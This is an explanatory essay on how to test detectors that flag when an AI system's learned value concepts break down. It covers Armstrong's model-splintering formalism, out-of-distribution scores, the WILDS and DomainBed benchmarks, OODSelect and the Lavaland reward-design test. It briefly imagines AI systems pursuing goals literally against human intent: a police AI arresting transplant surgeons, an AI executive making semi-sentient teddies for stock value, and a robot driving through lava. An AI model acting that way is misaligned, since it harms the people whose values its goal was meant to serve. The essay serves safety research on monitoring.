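# Testing detectors of value-concept breakdown when the relevant shifts are unknown in advance

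## What a splintering detector does and why testing one is hard

An AI system that makes decisions on people's behalf has to work with concepts such as "harm", "consent" or "death". Developers usually teach it a concept through examples from a limited range of situations. The concept tends to have one clear meaning within that range, but outside it the concept can have several possible meanings, and then the examples no longer settle what the system should do. Stuart Armstrong called this problem "model splintering" in *Generalised models*, a sequence of online posts that he began around 2020. Splintering happens when features or goals that had a single natural meaning in one model of the world lose that meaning in a richer model or in a wider set of situations.

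*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives death as an example. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and it occurred together with the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could soon be walking about. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons. The old definition was sound until medical advances separated features that used to occur together. Because death also matters to people, this is a case of what Rebecca Gorman and Armstrong call value splintering, in which a goal, a preference or a reward breaks down.

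A splintering detector is any procedure that scores a situation on whether a learned concept still applies to it and flags the situation when the score passes a threshold. The system might then stop, ask a person or act more cautiously. Developers can test such a detector on breakdowns that somebody has already thought of, but they want it mostly to catch unanticipated ones.

### Rubes, bleggs and rival goals

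Armstrong explains splintering with a toy example borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries*, in which two kinds of object come down a factory conveyor belt. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do.

Suppose a developer trains a machine to count rubes. Every rube in the training data is a smooth red cube that doesn't glow, and every blegg has none of these four features. "Count the red things", "count the cubes", "count the smooth things" and "count the things that don't glow" therefore all give the right answer on every training object. So does any mixture of the four whose weights add up to one. With equal weights, for example, a rube scores ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 and a blegg scores 0. Then a blue cube arrives that is smooth and doesn't glow. "Count the red things" gives it 0, "count the cubes" gives it 1, and the equal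 mixture gives it ¾. Nothing in the training data favours one of these answers over the others.

In Armstrong's notation, a model of the world is M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, such as colour and shape, or pressure and temperature in a model of gases. E is the set of environments, or situations, that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution that relates the features, for instance by giving the chance that a red object is also a cube. A second model M* refines M if it covers at least the same situations, possibly in finer detail, and predicts at least as well. *Model splintering formalism*, a companion post, defines how a goal carries over from M to M*. A map q takes situations in the new model back to their counterparts in the old one, where these exist. A new reward function R* is a refactoring of the old reward R if it gives each such situation e* the same reward that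 R gives its counterpart, so that R*(e*) = R(q(e*)). The refinement splinters the goal if there is no unique natural refactoring.

Without the word "natural", every refinement would splinter every goal, because anyone can write a rule like "count the red things, except that one over there", which fits the training data perfectly but disagrees with "count the red things" about one object. Armstrong rules out such cases by requiring simplicity, but he leaves open how simple a rule must be and how much disagreement between rules to tolerate. Anyone building a detector on this idea has to choose both, and two builders could reasonably disagree about whether a given object counts as a breakdown.

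Armstrong argues that a machine can detect that it has left its training distribution by looking for rival natural extensions of its original goal, even when the change is in a feature nobody noticed during training. Suppose rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium, but neither the human nor the machine knows this during training. The machine later learns about the metals, infers that all its training rubes must have contained palladium, and starts to encounter rubes that contain vanadium. "Count the red cubes" and "count the objects with palladium" are now rival extensions of its goal.

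The comparison must go back to training, though. Suppose a machine that registers only colour moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently. The goal "count the red things" carries over, since colour is all the machine has. If it then starts to register shape as well, the goal carries over again, because by this point it plainly concerns colour. Neither step produces a rival interpretation, so a detector that compared each update only with the one before would flag nothing. Yet the goal is ambiguous when compared directly with the training data, where red and cube always went together.

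The machine also has to represent the relevant feature at some point, as it does with the metals in the palladium example. A feature that never enters F creates no rival goals, and so no flag. One reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. These should not go into the bins, but a machine that doesn't track whether an object is on display cannot pick up the exception.

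Another commenter went further, writing that the machine-learning literature is full of uncertainty measures that are great for suppressing all kinds of failures, but that anyone who expects them to catch every bad situation will be disappointed. A mathematical proof supports the general point. Armstrong replied that he was thinking about how to automate the handling of these situations, with detection as one part of the process, and that detection was a matter of degree. This is a sensible way to design a system, but it is less helpful for testing one, since a graded score can also be low in exactly the situation that nobody foresaw. A tester still needs to know how well the detector works and in which situations.

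### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most working detectors come from a neighbouring field, the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. These detectors usually use a trained model and its training data to give each input a numerical score, then compare that score with a threshold (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). Some scores measure how far the model's internal features for the input are from those for the training examples, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the training examples spread in each direction. Other scores use the model's confidence in its answer or the disagreement within an ensemble of models.

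A made-up example with nine situations shows how testers grade such a score. The concept breaks down in four of them, which the detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five are ordinary and score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags three of the four breakdowns, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five ordinary cases, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four breakdowns but raises the false-alarm rate to 60%.

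AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the score over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random breakdown scores above a random ordinary case. The four breakdowns and five ordinary cases here form 20 pairs. The breakdowns at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five ordinary cases, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above two, for a total of 16. The AUROC is 16/20 = 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

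These numbers can make the detector look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose breakdowns are rare, say 10 in every 10,000 situations. At 75% detection and 20% false alarms, the detector would catch seven or eight of them but raise about 2,000 false alarms, and people would stop reading its alarms.

Developers can measure a false-alarm rate using only ordinary cases, which they have plenty of, but to measure a detection rate they need a collection of breakdowns. The detection rate is an average over whatever breakdowns the testers collected, so readers need to know what those were to interpret a figure like "75% detection".

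### Novelty and value relevance

Scores like these respond to inputs that look unusual, but a splintering detector should respond when the concept stops applying, whether or not the input looks unusual. The table gives an invented case for each combination of these two conditions, using "consent" in a hospital as the concept.

| | The concept holds | The concept breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks familiar** | A patient talks to the surgeon and signs the usual form for a routine operation. A novelty score stays low, which is right. | A patient signs the usual form for the usual blood test, but the laboratory can now read her genome from the sample, and with it facts about her sisters, who signed nothing. A novelty score stays low and misses the problem. |
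| **Looks new** | A deaf patient agrees to the operation through a sign-language interpreter on a video link. A novelty score is high and raises a false alarm. | A patient is in a coma, and a chatbot built from her old messages agrees to the operation for her. A novelty score is high, which is right. |

A novelty score alone fails in the top-right and bottom-left cells, and tuning the threshold better won't fix this. Lowering it enough to flag the blood test would also flag every routine operation, and raising it enough to let the video link through could also let the chatbot through.

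Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured both kinds of error in one experiment. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is a pretrained model that reads a table of labelled examples and classifies new rows without further training. The team took 14 datasets in which the later data differed from the earlier data. They counted a shift as harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and as benign otherwise. They then set each detector to a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data.

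One detector, a statistical test of how far two collections of data differ, flagged at least 91% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets. But it also flagged essentially every batch on five of the seven benign ones. One of these was a dataset on adults' incomes, where the model had become 9.4 points more accurate after the shift. The Mahalanobis distance produced both false alarms and misses. It flagged essentially every batch of the income data, but only 18% of the batches in Waterbirds, a collection of bird images on which the model lost 11.6 points of accuracy.

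Nguyen and colleagues built their own detector to track harm more closely. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still getting a small set of labelled, ordinary examples right. These two goals conflict on ordinary data. They conflict less on shifted data, so the error on the labelled examples drops, and a low error triggers the flag. The better of the detector's two versions caught at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and gave false alarms on fewer of the benign ones than its competitors did. It still flagged nearly every batch on two benign datasets, which covered bank marketing and diabetes patients. The team explains that harm depends on how often the new data land where the model makes mistakes, while the score responds to changes anywhere in the input, and that this applies to any monitor of this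 type.

Their theory limits the false-alarm rate if the developer fixes all settings beforehand. The rate then stays below the chosen 5% plus 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration rounds, or about 7% with the 50 rounds they used. But their theorem about detecting shifts requires a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

"Harm" here means lost accuracy, measured against labels that everyone accepts. The team puts concept shift, where the right answer for a given input changes, outside the detector's scope, and the blood test is close to being a case of it.

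Li and colleagues explain why novelty scores fail so often. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score picked out the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The model could tell cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so it represented dogs as similar to cats. Confidence scores have a different weakness, which is that they also react to ambiguity in ordinary pictures. Many training-style photographs contain several objects and fit several labels, and the scores separated these from truly foreign images with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

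Value relevance depends on what the concept is for, which no measure of distance or confidence contains. In *Disguised Queries*, about 2% of normal-looking bleggs contain palladium. If the factory sorts objects for their metal, such a blegg belongs in the rube bin. If somebody wants to guess which objects glow in the dark, it should count as a blegg, because palladium bleggs glow about as often as other bleggs. The same object is therefore a breakdown for one purpose and ordinary for another. A tester who wants to fill the right-hand column of the table has to say what the concept is for before labelling anything.

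Sometimes even that isn't enough. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive told to maximise the company's stock value. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans further production and the company folds, but the shareholders own the only teddies in existence and gain considerable status from them. Armstrong calls making the teddies a "moral surprise". Most people have no settled view of it, and his own reaction is that he would need to think and learn more. Sending the share price to zero is also unexpected, but it is not a moral surprise, since one can weigh what the teddies are worth to their owners against the lost shares.

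So a tester has no answer key. Marking the teddies "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would be wrong because their status is undecided, and a good detector should flag them for that reason. Armstrong distinguishes values that people hold but have not spelled out in enough detail from values that are themselves underdefined. More human feedback settles questions about the first kind, but asking people again about the second may just produce a different answer each time.

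### Unknown to whom

The teddy bears are outside the AI's training examples, and its designers had not thought of them either. Discussions of "unknown" shifts often fail to distinguish these two facts.

A shift can be known to the people who built a detector but unknown to the detector itself, meaning that its training data and settings contain no trace of the shift. Most benchmark tests meet this condition at best, and some fall short of it. For example, in the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the team chose the learning rate for each dataset partly by looking at data they knew to be shifted, so some knowledge of the test reached the detector. They say that their false-alarm guarantee does not cover this procedure. A single fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, so the results probably don't depend on this choice.

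A shift can also be unknown to the detector's builders if someone else chose it and kept it secret. The builders then can't tune the detector for it, even by accident. But the shift is still limited to what a person can think of.

Finally, a shift can be unknown to everyone when the builders freeze the detector. Testers can't deliberately include such a shift in a test, because by the time they write it down, someone has thought of it. Armstrong's teddies stopped being unknown in this sense once he described them. Testers can instead wait for new events, or freeze a detector as of a past date and run it on the surprises that followed.

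Formal work on novelty faces a similar problem. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) counts a situation as new if what an agent perceives differs enough from everything it has perceived before. A change in the world can then be "imperceptible" because the agent's observations look the same as always, as the blood test is for a detector that reads only consent forms. Novelty can also be "faux", when the observation looks new but the world contains nothing new. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty by the environment instead, arguing that if novelty depends on experience, two agents can face the same novelty only if their past experience is identical. A test shift may likewise be new to a small model but familiar to a large one whose training covered much of the internet, so equal scores on the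 same test need not mean equal skill at handling unknown shifts. Neither definition determines whether the novelty affects anything people value.

Any test of a splintering detector, then, uses only shifts that somebody could think of or that have already happened. It is unclear how well success on those shifts predicts success on others. It could be a good predictor if unforeseen shifts resemble the tested ones in whatever way the detector relies on. A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much this resemblance can matter. They trained a classifier on two classes, keyboards and porcupines, and added a third class for "anything else", filled with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to its examples, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes the model was supposed to recognise.

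## WILDS and DomainBed: shifts chosen and labelled in advance

Anyone testing a detector could use the many shifts that machine-learning researchers have already gathered into public benchmark suites. The two main suites are DomainBed and WILDS. Both contain datasets in which the test data come from a different source than the training data, and both measure how accurate models remain. Their shifts are planted, meaning that the designers chose them beforehand and can label them, but those in WILDS are real differences, such as those between hospitals, cameras or countries.

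### How WILDS is built

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled the ten datasets in *WILDS* with help from experts in the relevant fields. Each data point has an input x, a correct answer y and a domain label d, which records the source of the input.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photo | Camera (323) | Domain |
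| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue image | Hospital (5) | Domain |
| RxRx1 | Which gene was altered in a cell | Experimental batch (51) | Domain |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of laboratory tests on a molecule | Molecular scaffold (120,084) | Domain |
| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads in a photo | Place and time (47) | Domain |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of an online comment | Demographic group (16) | Subpopulation |
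| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | Year and region (16 × 5) | Both |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | Country, rural or urban (23 × 2) | Both |
| Amazon | Sentiment of a product review | User (2,586) | Both |
| Py150 | Next piece of program code | Code repository (8,421) | Both |

Koh and colleagues treat each domain as a fixed probability distribution P_d over inputs and answers. The training data and the test data are then two mixtures of domains from one list, with different weights q:

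P_train = Σ q_d^train · P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test · P_d

In a domain shift, which Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, none of the test domains occur in training. The test data might come from a new hospital or camera, for example. The usual score is the average over the test data. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions, and the usual score is the model's accuracy on its worst domain. FMoW combines the two, since its test images come from later years and researchers also compare regions. In Koh and colleagues' example, accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas but 32.8% for Africa, so the score is 32.8%.

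Every shift in this notation is a change in the weights on a list of domains. Someone has to write that list first, so a difference that nobody thought to record as a domain has no corresponding value of d.

Koh and colleagues chose WILDS datasets in which the shift substantially lowers accuracy and reflects a realistic use of the model. They also wanted developers to have a fair chance of coping with the shift, since no model can be expected to generalize to arbitrary shifts. Each training set therefore covers several domains, from which a model might learn what varies and what stays the same. These criteria suit comparisons of training methods, but they exclude two kinds of shift needed for testing detectors. Harmless shifts are needed to measure false alarms, and shifts unlike anything in the training data are where a detector of value-concept breakdown is most needed.

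### Tumours and toxic comments

Camelyon17 contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Researchers train a model to tell tumour from normal tissue using images from some of the hospitals, then test it on images from a different one. The differences between hospitals were not created by editing the images, so a model that fails the test would also make mistakes on real patients' tissue at the new hospital.

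However, "tumour" means the same thing at every hospital, so when the model fails, a pathologist could still give the right answer. Images from a new hospital look different but the concept holds, which makes this a case of novelty without value relevance. A detector that flags the new hospital may be very useful, but its success is evidence only that it can detect changes in appearance.

CivilComments comes closer to a value concept. Its 448,000 online comments are labelled toxic or not toxic, and its domains depend on which identities a comment mentions, such as Christian, Muslim, Black, white, male or female. A model that has mostly seen a religion or a race mentioned in abusive comments may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. All the domains appear in the training data, some only rarely, and the aim is high accuracy in each without telling the model which domain a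 test comment belongs to.

People disagree about what is toxic, and their judgments depend on who is speaking to whom. A word that is an insult from a stranger may be affectionate between members of the group it describes. A comment that uses such a word would be a good case for a splintering detector to flag, but the dataset labels it either toxic or not toxic. A detector that flagged it as undecided would get no credit, and the flag might count as a false alarm if the classifier agreed with the label.

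### Turning an accuracy test into a detector test

WILDS comes with scores for classifiers, but to test a detector on it, a tester has to add several things, starting with a threshold. The tester would freeze the classifier and the detector after training, then set the threshold on ordinary held-out examples from the training domains, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them. No data from the test domains should influence this choice.

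The tester must then decide what counts as a breakdown, and this choice can greatly change the measured detection rate. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images from a new hospital and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The detector flags 300 images, including 150 of the errors. If every image from the new hospital counts as a breakdown, the detection rate is 300/1,000, or 30%. If only the classifier's errors count, the detection rate is 150/200, or 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 150/800, or about 19%. WILDS supports the first definition with its domain labels and the second with its answer labels. A third definition, which would count comments where "toxic" no longer has a clear meaning, would need new labels from people who were allowed to answer "it depends".

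Harmless shifts have to come from outside the main WILDS suite. Koh and colleagues examined several datasets but left them out of the suite because the shift caused no appreciable drop in accuracy. These include road scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews from different users and times. Running a detector on these datasets would show whether it reacts to novelty alone, as those tested by Nguyen and colleagues often did.

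The tester also has to count shifts rather than images. A detector that flags 90% of 100,000 images from one new hospital has still been tested on only one shift. Holding out each of the five hospitals in turn would give five results, but all for the same kind of shift. They would provide little evidence of how the detector would respond to a different kind, such as a change in what doctors consider a disease.

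A held-out test domain may not be new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard DomainBed protocol because the usual definition of an unseen test domain does not specify what data was used in pretraining, the earlier and broader training from which most models start. For example, the pretraining data may already have included sketches before a researcher holds sketches out as the test domain.

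### Accuracy on the line

Among the many models researchers have run on these suites, those that are more accurate on data like their training data also tend to be more accurate on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports this pattern for variants of two standard image collections, an artificial task on the position of objects, and the satellite and wildlife images from WILDS.

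The formal definition first stretches accuracies with the function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns accuracies of 50%, 84%, 97.7% and 99.9% into about 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that progress near 100% counts for more. A set of models f is on the line if there are a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

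Here acc_ID is accuracy in distribution, on data from the training source, and acc_OOD is accuracy out of distribution. With a = 2 and no tolerance, a model with 97.7% accuracy in distribution has 84% out of distribution, and a model with 84% in distribution has 69%. Both models lose a lot of accuracy after the shift, but they keep their order. This explains how the shifts in WILDS can greatly reduce accuracy while its datasets still follow the line.

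If the pattern holds generally, developers could improve a model on the data they have and expect it to improve on data they don't have. The pattern also fits a result from DomainBed. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built that suite from seven datasets and compared nine training algorithms on it. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples, matched the state of the art when implemented carefully. Several specialised algorithms had been designed to ignore links that hold only in some domains, but this gave them no advantage on these datasets.

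### Do the benchmarks contain the failure they are meant to test?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that the benchmarks lack the shifts that would make such unreliable links, called spurious correlations, harmful. On their view, the benchmark results are not evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

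A classifier of cows and camels illustrates their argument (the numbers are made up). One model uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the background. In 95% of the training photos, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, so this model is right 95% of the time and appears to be better. A tester then collects photos in a new country, where this link between animal and background holds in 92% of cases. The background model drops to 92% but still beats the shape model, and the two are on the line. The tester would therefore choose the wrong model even though the test contains a real shift.

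If the link held in only 50% of the new photos, the background would carry no information and the second model would be right half the time. At 10%, it would be right 10% of the time. In both cases the model that was better in training does worse after the shift, and the accuracy-on-the-line pattern disappears. With these numbers, the test exposes the background model only when the link holds in fewer than 90% of the photos.

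Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo gave the general condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024). A dataset is a reliable test if the shift reverses the non-causal correlations with the label, or weakens their signal enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. The team then audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, so they called those datasets misspecified for this purpose. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

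Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing it at another hospital may not reveal this problem, because treated patients have chest tubes there too.

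*OoD-Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. The classic example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are red or green and the link between colour and label flips between training and test. Much of the earlier work concentrated on datasets with diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of WILDS and DomainBed. Apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets are not about spurious correlations, and the satellite dataset in WILDS tests on images from later years without reversing any link found in training. Waterbirds does contain a spurious correlation, between birds and their backgrounds, but has no unseen test domain.

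### OODSelect and the failures inside the averages

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the same suites for the expected failures that had not appeared. They suspected that the shifted data contained groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution do worse, and that averaging over all the shifted data hid this pattern.

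This can happen with as few as ten images and three models. In an invented example, the models score 70%, 80% and 90% in distribution. They get four, six and eight of the first eight shifted images right, and two, one and none of the last two. Their totals are six, seven and eight out of ten, so their accuracies on the whole set fall on the line. On the last two images alone, their accuracies are 100%, 50% and 0%, the reverse of their order in distribution.

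The team's method, OODSelect, looks for such a group automatically. Let Z_ij be 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise, and let s_j be 1 if the method selects example j. For a chosen size S, the accuracy of model i on the selected examples is (1/S) Σ_j Z_ij s_j. The method then solves

minimise corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD^s) over s, subject to Σ_j s_j = S

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation across models, after the same stretching as before. There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty λ(S − Σ_j s_j)² for missing the chosen size, and improves the selection step by step with gradient descent.

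A search through so many subsets could find a pattern by luck, so the number and variety of models matter. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, whereas previous studies had typically used tens. The image models ranged from early networks to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. The team selected each subset with 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and computed the final correlations on the remaining 20%. They also tried selecting subsets with one family of models and testing on another, which changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion.

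The table gives the results for the usual held-out source in each dataset. The last column uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Dataset | Models | Correlation on all shifted data | Correlation on the selected subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photos) | 2,980 | 0.89 | −0.77 on 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.22 |
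| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.86 | −0.60 on 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | −0.96 on 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.73 |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 4,200 | 0.95 | −0.33 on 800 of 2,656 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | −0.54 on 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | −0.62 on 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.28 |
| PACS (objects drawn as sketches) | 2,804 | 0.81 | −0.30 on 250 of 3,929 | 0.35 |

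The clearest case is CivilComments, where models that judged toxicity better in distribution judged it worse on nearly half of the shifted comments, by both measures of correlation. The X-ray result is also strong, although the paper is inconsistent about its size. For the 55,000 images, the correlation is −0.60 in one figure but −0.46 in the full list of results. That list also gives −0.83 on 50,000 images, with a similar rank correlation, so the reversal holds whichever of the first two numbers is right.

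The evidence is weaker elsewhere. In PACS, only about 6% of the sketches reach even a modest negative correlation, and the rank correlation on them is positive. The two measures also disagree on the 60,000 images from hospital 5, which suggests that a few extreme models drive the negative correlation there, though both measures are negative on a smaller subset of 15,000 images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions are unchanged under rank correlation, which is true for the X-rays and the comments but not for the full table. They also say that a dataset may contain no subset with a negative correlation.

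Two controls help to interpret the reversals. The first used random subsets of the same size, and the correlation stayed positive at 0.89 for 1,000 wildlife photos, 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.98 for 25,000 comments. A smaller sample alone therefore does not produce the effect. The second control used the examples that the most models got wrong. It should have produced the same reversals if OODSelect's examples were just hard or randomly mislabelled. Its correlations were mostly near zero, because nearly all models fail on small sets of very hard examples, which leaves no ranking to reverse. Some were negative, reaching −0.44 on 7,500 X-rays, but OODSelect reached −0.98 at that size.

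It is harder to say what the selected examples have in common. In the wildlife photos, the method tended to select bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out those in the centre of a daylight picture. The X-ray subset had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lung's lining (68% against 61%), and also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Most of the datasets have no such patient or image records. The team used language and vision models to describe the subsets, but the descriptions were not consistent or robust. So OODSelect can find a shift that nobody listed, but it returns a set of examples and often doesn't identify the cause.

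For a concept like toxicity, the result could also reflect inconsistent labelling. The hardest-example control addresses random errors in the labels, but people may have labelled some kinds of comment by a different standard than others. A model that had learned the majority's standard well would then disagree with the labels more often on those comments. The 25,000 comments could include both cases where models rely on a bad shortcut and cases where the label is disputable. A tester interested in splintering would need people to reread the comments to separate the two.

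### Reasons to keep using the suites

The suites are still useful because they use real data, and success on artificial shifts often fails to carry over to real ones. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand blurred or noisy images but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved performance on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, a task close to detection. Across 29 datasets, the ten prediction methods worked on artificial corruptions but did poorly on complex natural shifts. A developer who had tested a detector only on added noise could easily overestimate how well it would work on natural shifts.

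Common protocols have also corrected the field's mistakes. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most earlier reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. Detector research needs a common protocol too, because a builder who can choose the shifts, the threshold and the definition of a breakdown can make most detectors look good.

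Many real shifts do follow the line, so a team moving a wildlife classifier to a new camera can reasonably expect the better model to remain better on average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss the further view that a correlation which still holds in the new setting is not spurious, since it still helps. They reply that a correlation can hold on average in both settings while harming a subgroup in each, as with gender and occupation in a recommendation system. I think this reply is right where the subgroup matters to people, but it makes the choice of which subgroups to examine partly a moral one.

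The two papers by Salaudeen's groups also qualify each other. The audit treats a dataset on the line as lacking harmful spurious shifts, while OODSelect finds such shifts inside the same datasets. Both can be right if the audit's claim is about the average score and OODSelect's is about individual examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in the proceedings abstract that the line "can be" a product of aggregation, which fits the mixed results better than the "is often" in another version.

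### What an average can hide about a detector

A detector's score is an average too, and it can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose a developer tests a detector on X-rays from a new hospital, where the classifier makes 1,000 errors. Of these, 900 occur because the new scanner produces greyer images, and the other 100 are on untreated patients, who have no chest tube. The detector flags 880 of the scanner errors and 5 of the errors on untreated patients. Its overall detection rate is 88.5%, but it misses 95% of the errors on untreated patients. The developer listed only "new hospital" as the shift and has no label for the missing chest tubes.

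Reporting the worst domain, as WILDS does for subpopulation shifts, protects against this only if the untreated patients are a domain on the list. Novelty scores may be especially poor at finding such groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the shifted images farthest from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. When they selected ten sketches from PACS this way, the correlation was 0.52, compared with −0.48 for OODSelect. Across datasets, selection by distance consistently missed the weak and negative correlations. An X-ray without a chest tube is an ordinary picture, so a detector based on distance would be unlikely to flag it.

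Testers could use the published OODSelect subsets as an additional check by reporting a detector's results on the selected examples separately. This would test unlisted shifts better than the full benchmark does, because the detector's builders had no named shift to tune against. But now that the subsets are public, builders can tune on them too. The subsets also depend on the models used to select them. When the team tried vision-language models, which classify images without training on the particular dataset, the correlations on the selected examples were positive again, from 0.62 to 1.00. The team warns against reading this as robustness, since those models may have seen the images before, or both halves of the data may be equally unfamiliar to them. In either case, a subset that exposes one classifier's failures may not expose another's, so a detector built around a newer model would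 need a new search.

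## Lavaland, HappyFaces and ACE: tests built so that a concept comes apart

Public benchmark suites take their shifts from the real world, so the breakdown a tester wants to study may be missing or hidden in an average. A tester can instead build a test around a concept with two possible meanings, using training examples on which the meanings always agree and test cases on which they differ. The tester then knows exactly which cases the training data leave ambiguous and can check whether a system detects them. As with any planted shift, though, the tester has to think of the two meanings in advance.

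### A robot whose designer forgot about lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early test of this kind, called Lavaland. An engineer wants a robot to cross a grid to a target quickly while staying off the grass. She writes a reward function for maps of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later works on maps that also contain lava. The function gives lava no meaningful value, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through it.

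The team's remedy is to treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and not as a definition of it. The reward for a route ξ is wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts the features along the route, such as squares of grass, and w gives the value of each feature. Alice chose the weights w̃ for a training map M̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ on that map. The probability that her true weights are w is then

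P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward. The exponential is large if her reward produces behaviour on the training map that is good according to w. Z(w) adds up the same quantity over all the rewards she could have written, so w gains probability only to the extent that her reward does better under w than the alternatives. β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards.

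The training map contains no lava, so the lava count is zero for her reward and for every alternative. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns that Alice dislikes grass but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each dirt square scores −1 point and that a lava square is equally likely to score −10, −1 or +8. A short route crosses four dirt squares and one lava square, while a detour crosses eight dirt squares. The short route scores −14, −5 or +4, an average of −5. The detour always scores −8, so a robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava.

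Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a risk-averse planner instead. It samples several sets of weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case reward. In the example, the worst case is −14 for the short route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The planner can look for the worst weights once for the whole route or separately for each square. The second method was substantially more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because it needs only, for each terrain, at least one sampled set of weights that makes it bad, whereas the first needs a single set that makes every terrain bad.

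The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The team counted how often the robot touched lava. The risk-averse robot reliably avoided lava in the simplest versions of the test, and overall it substantially outperformed a robot that optimized Alice's reward as written.

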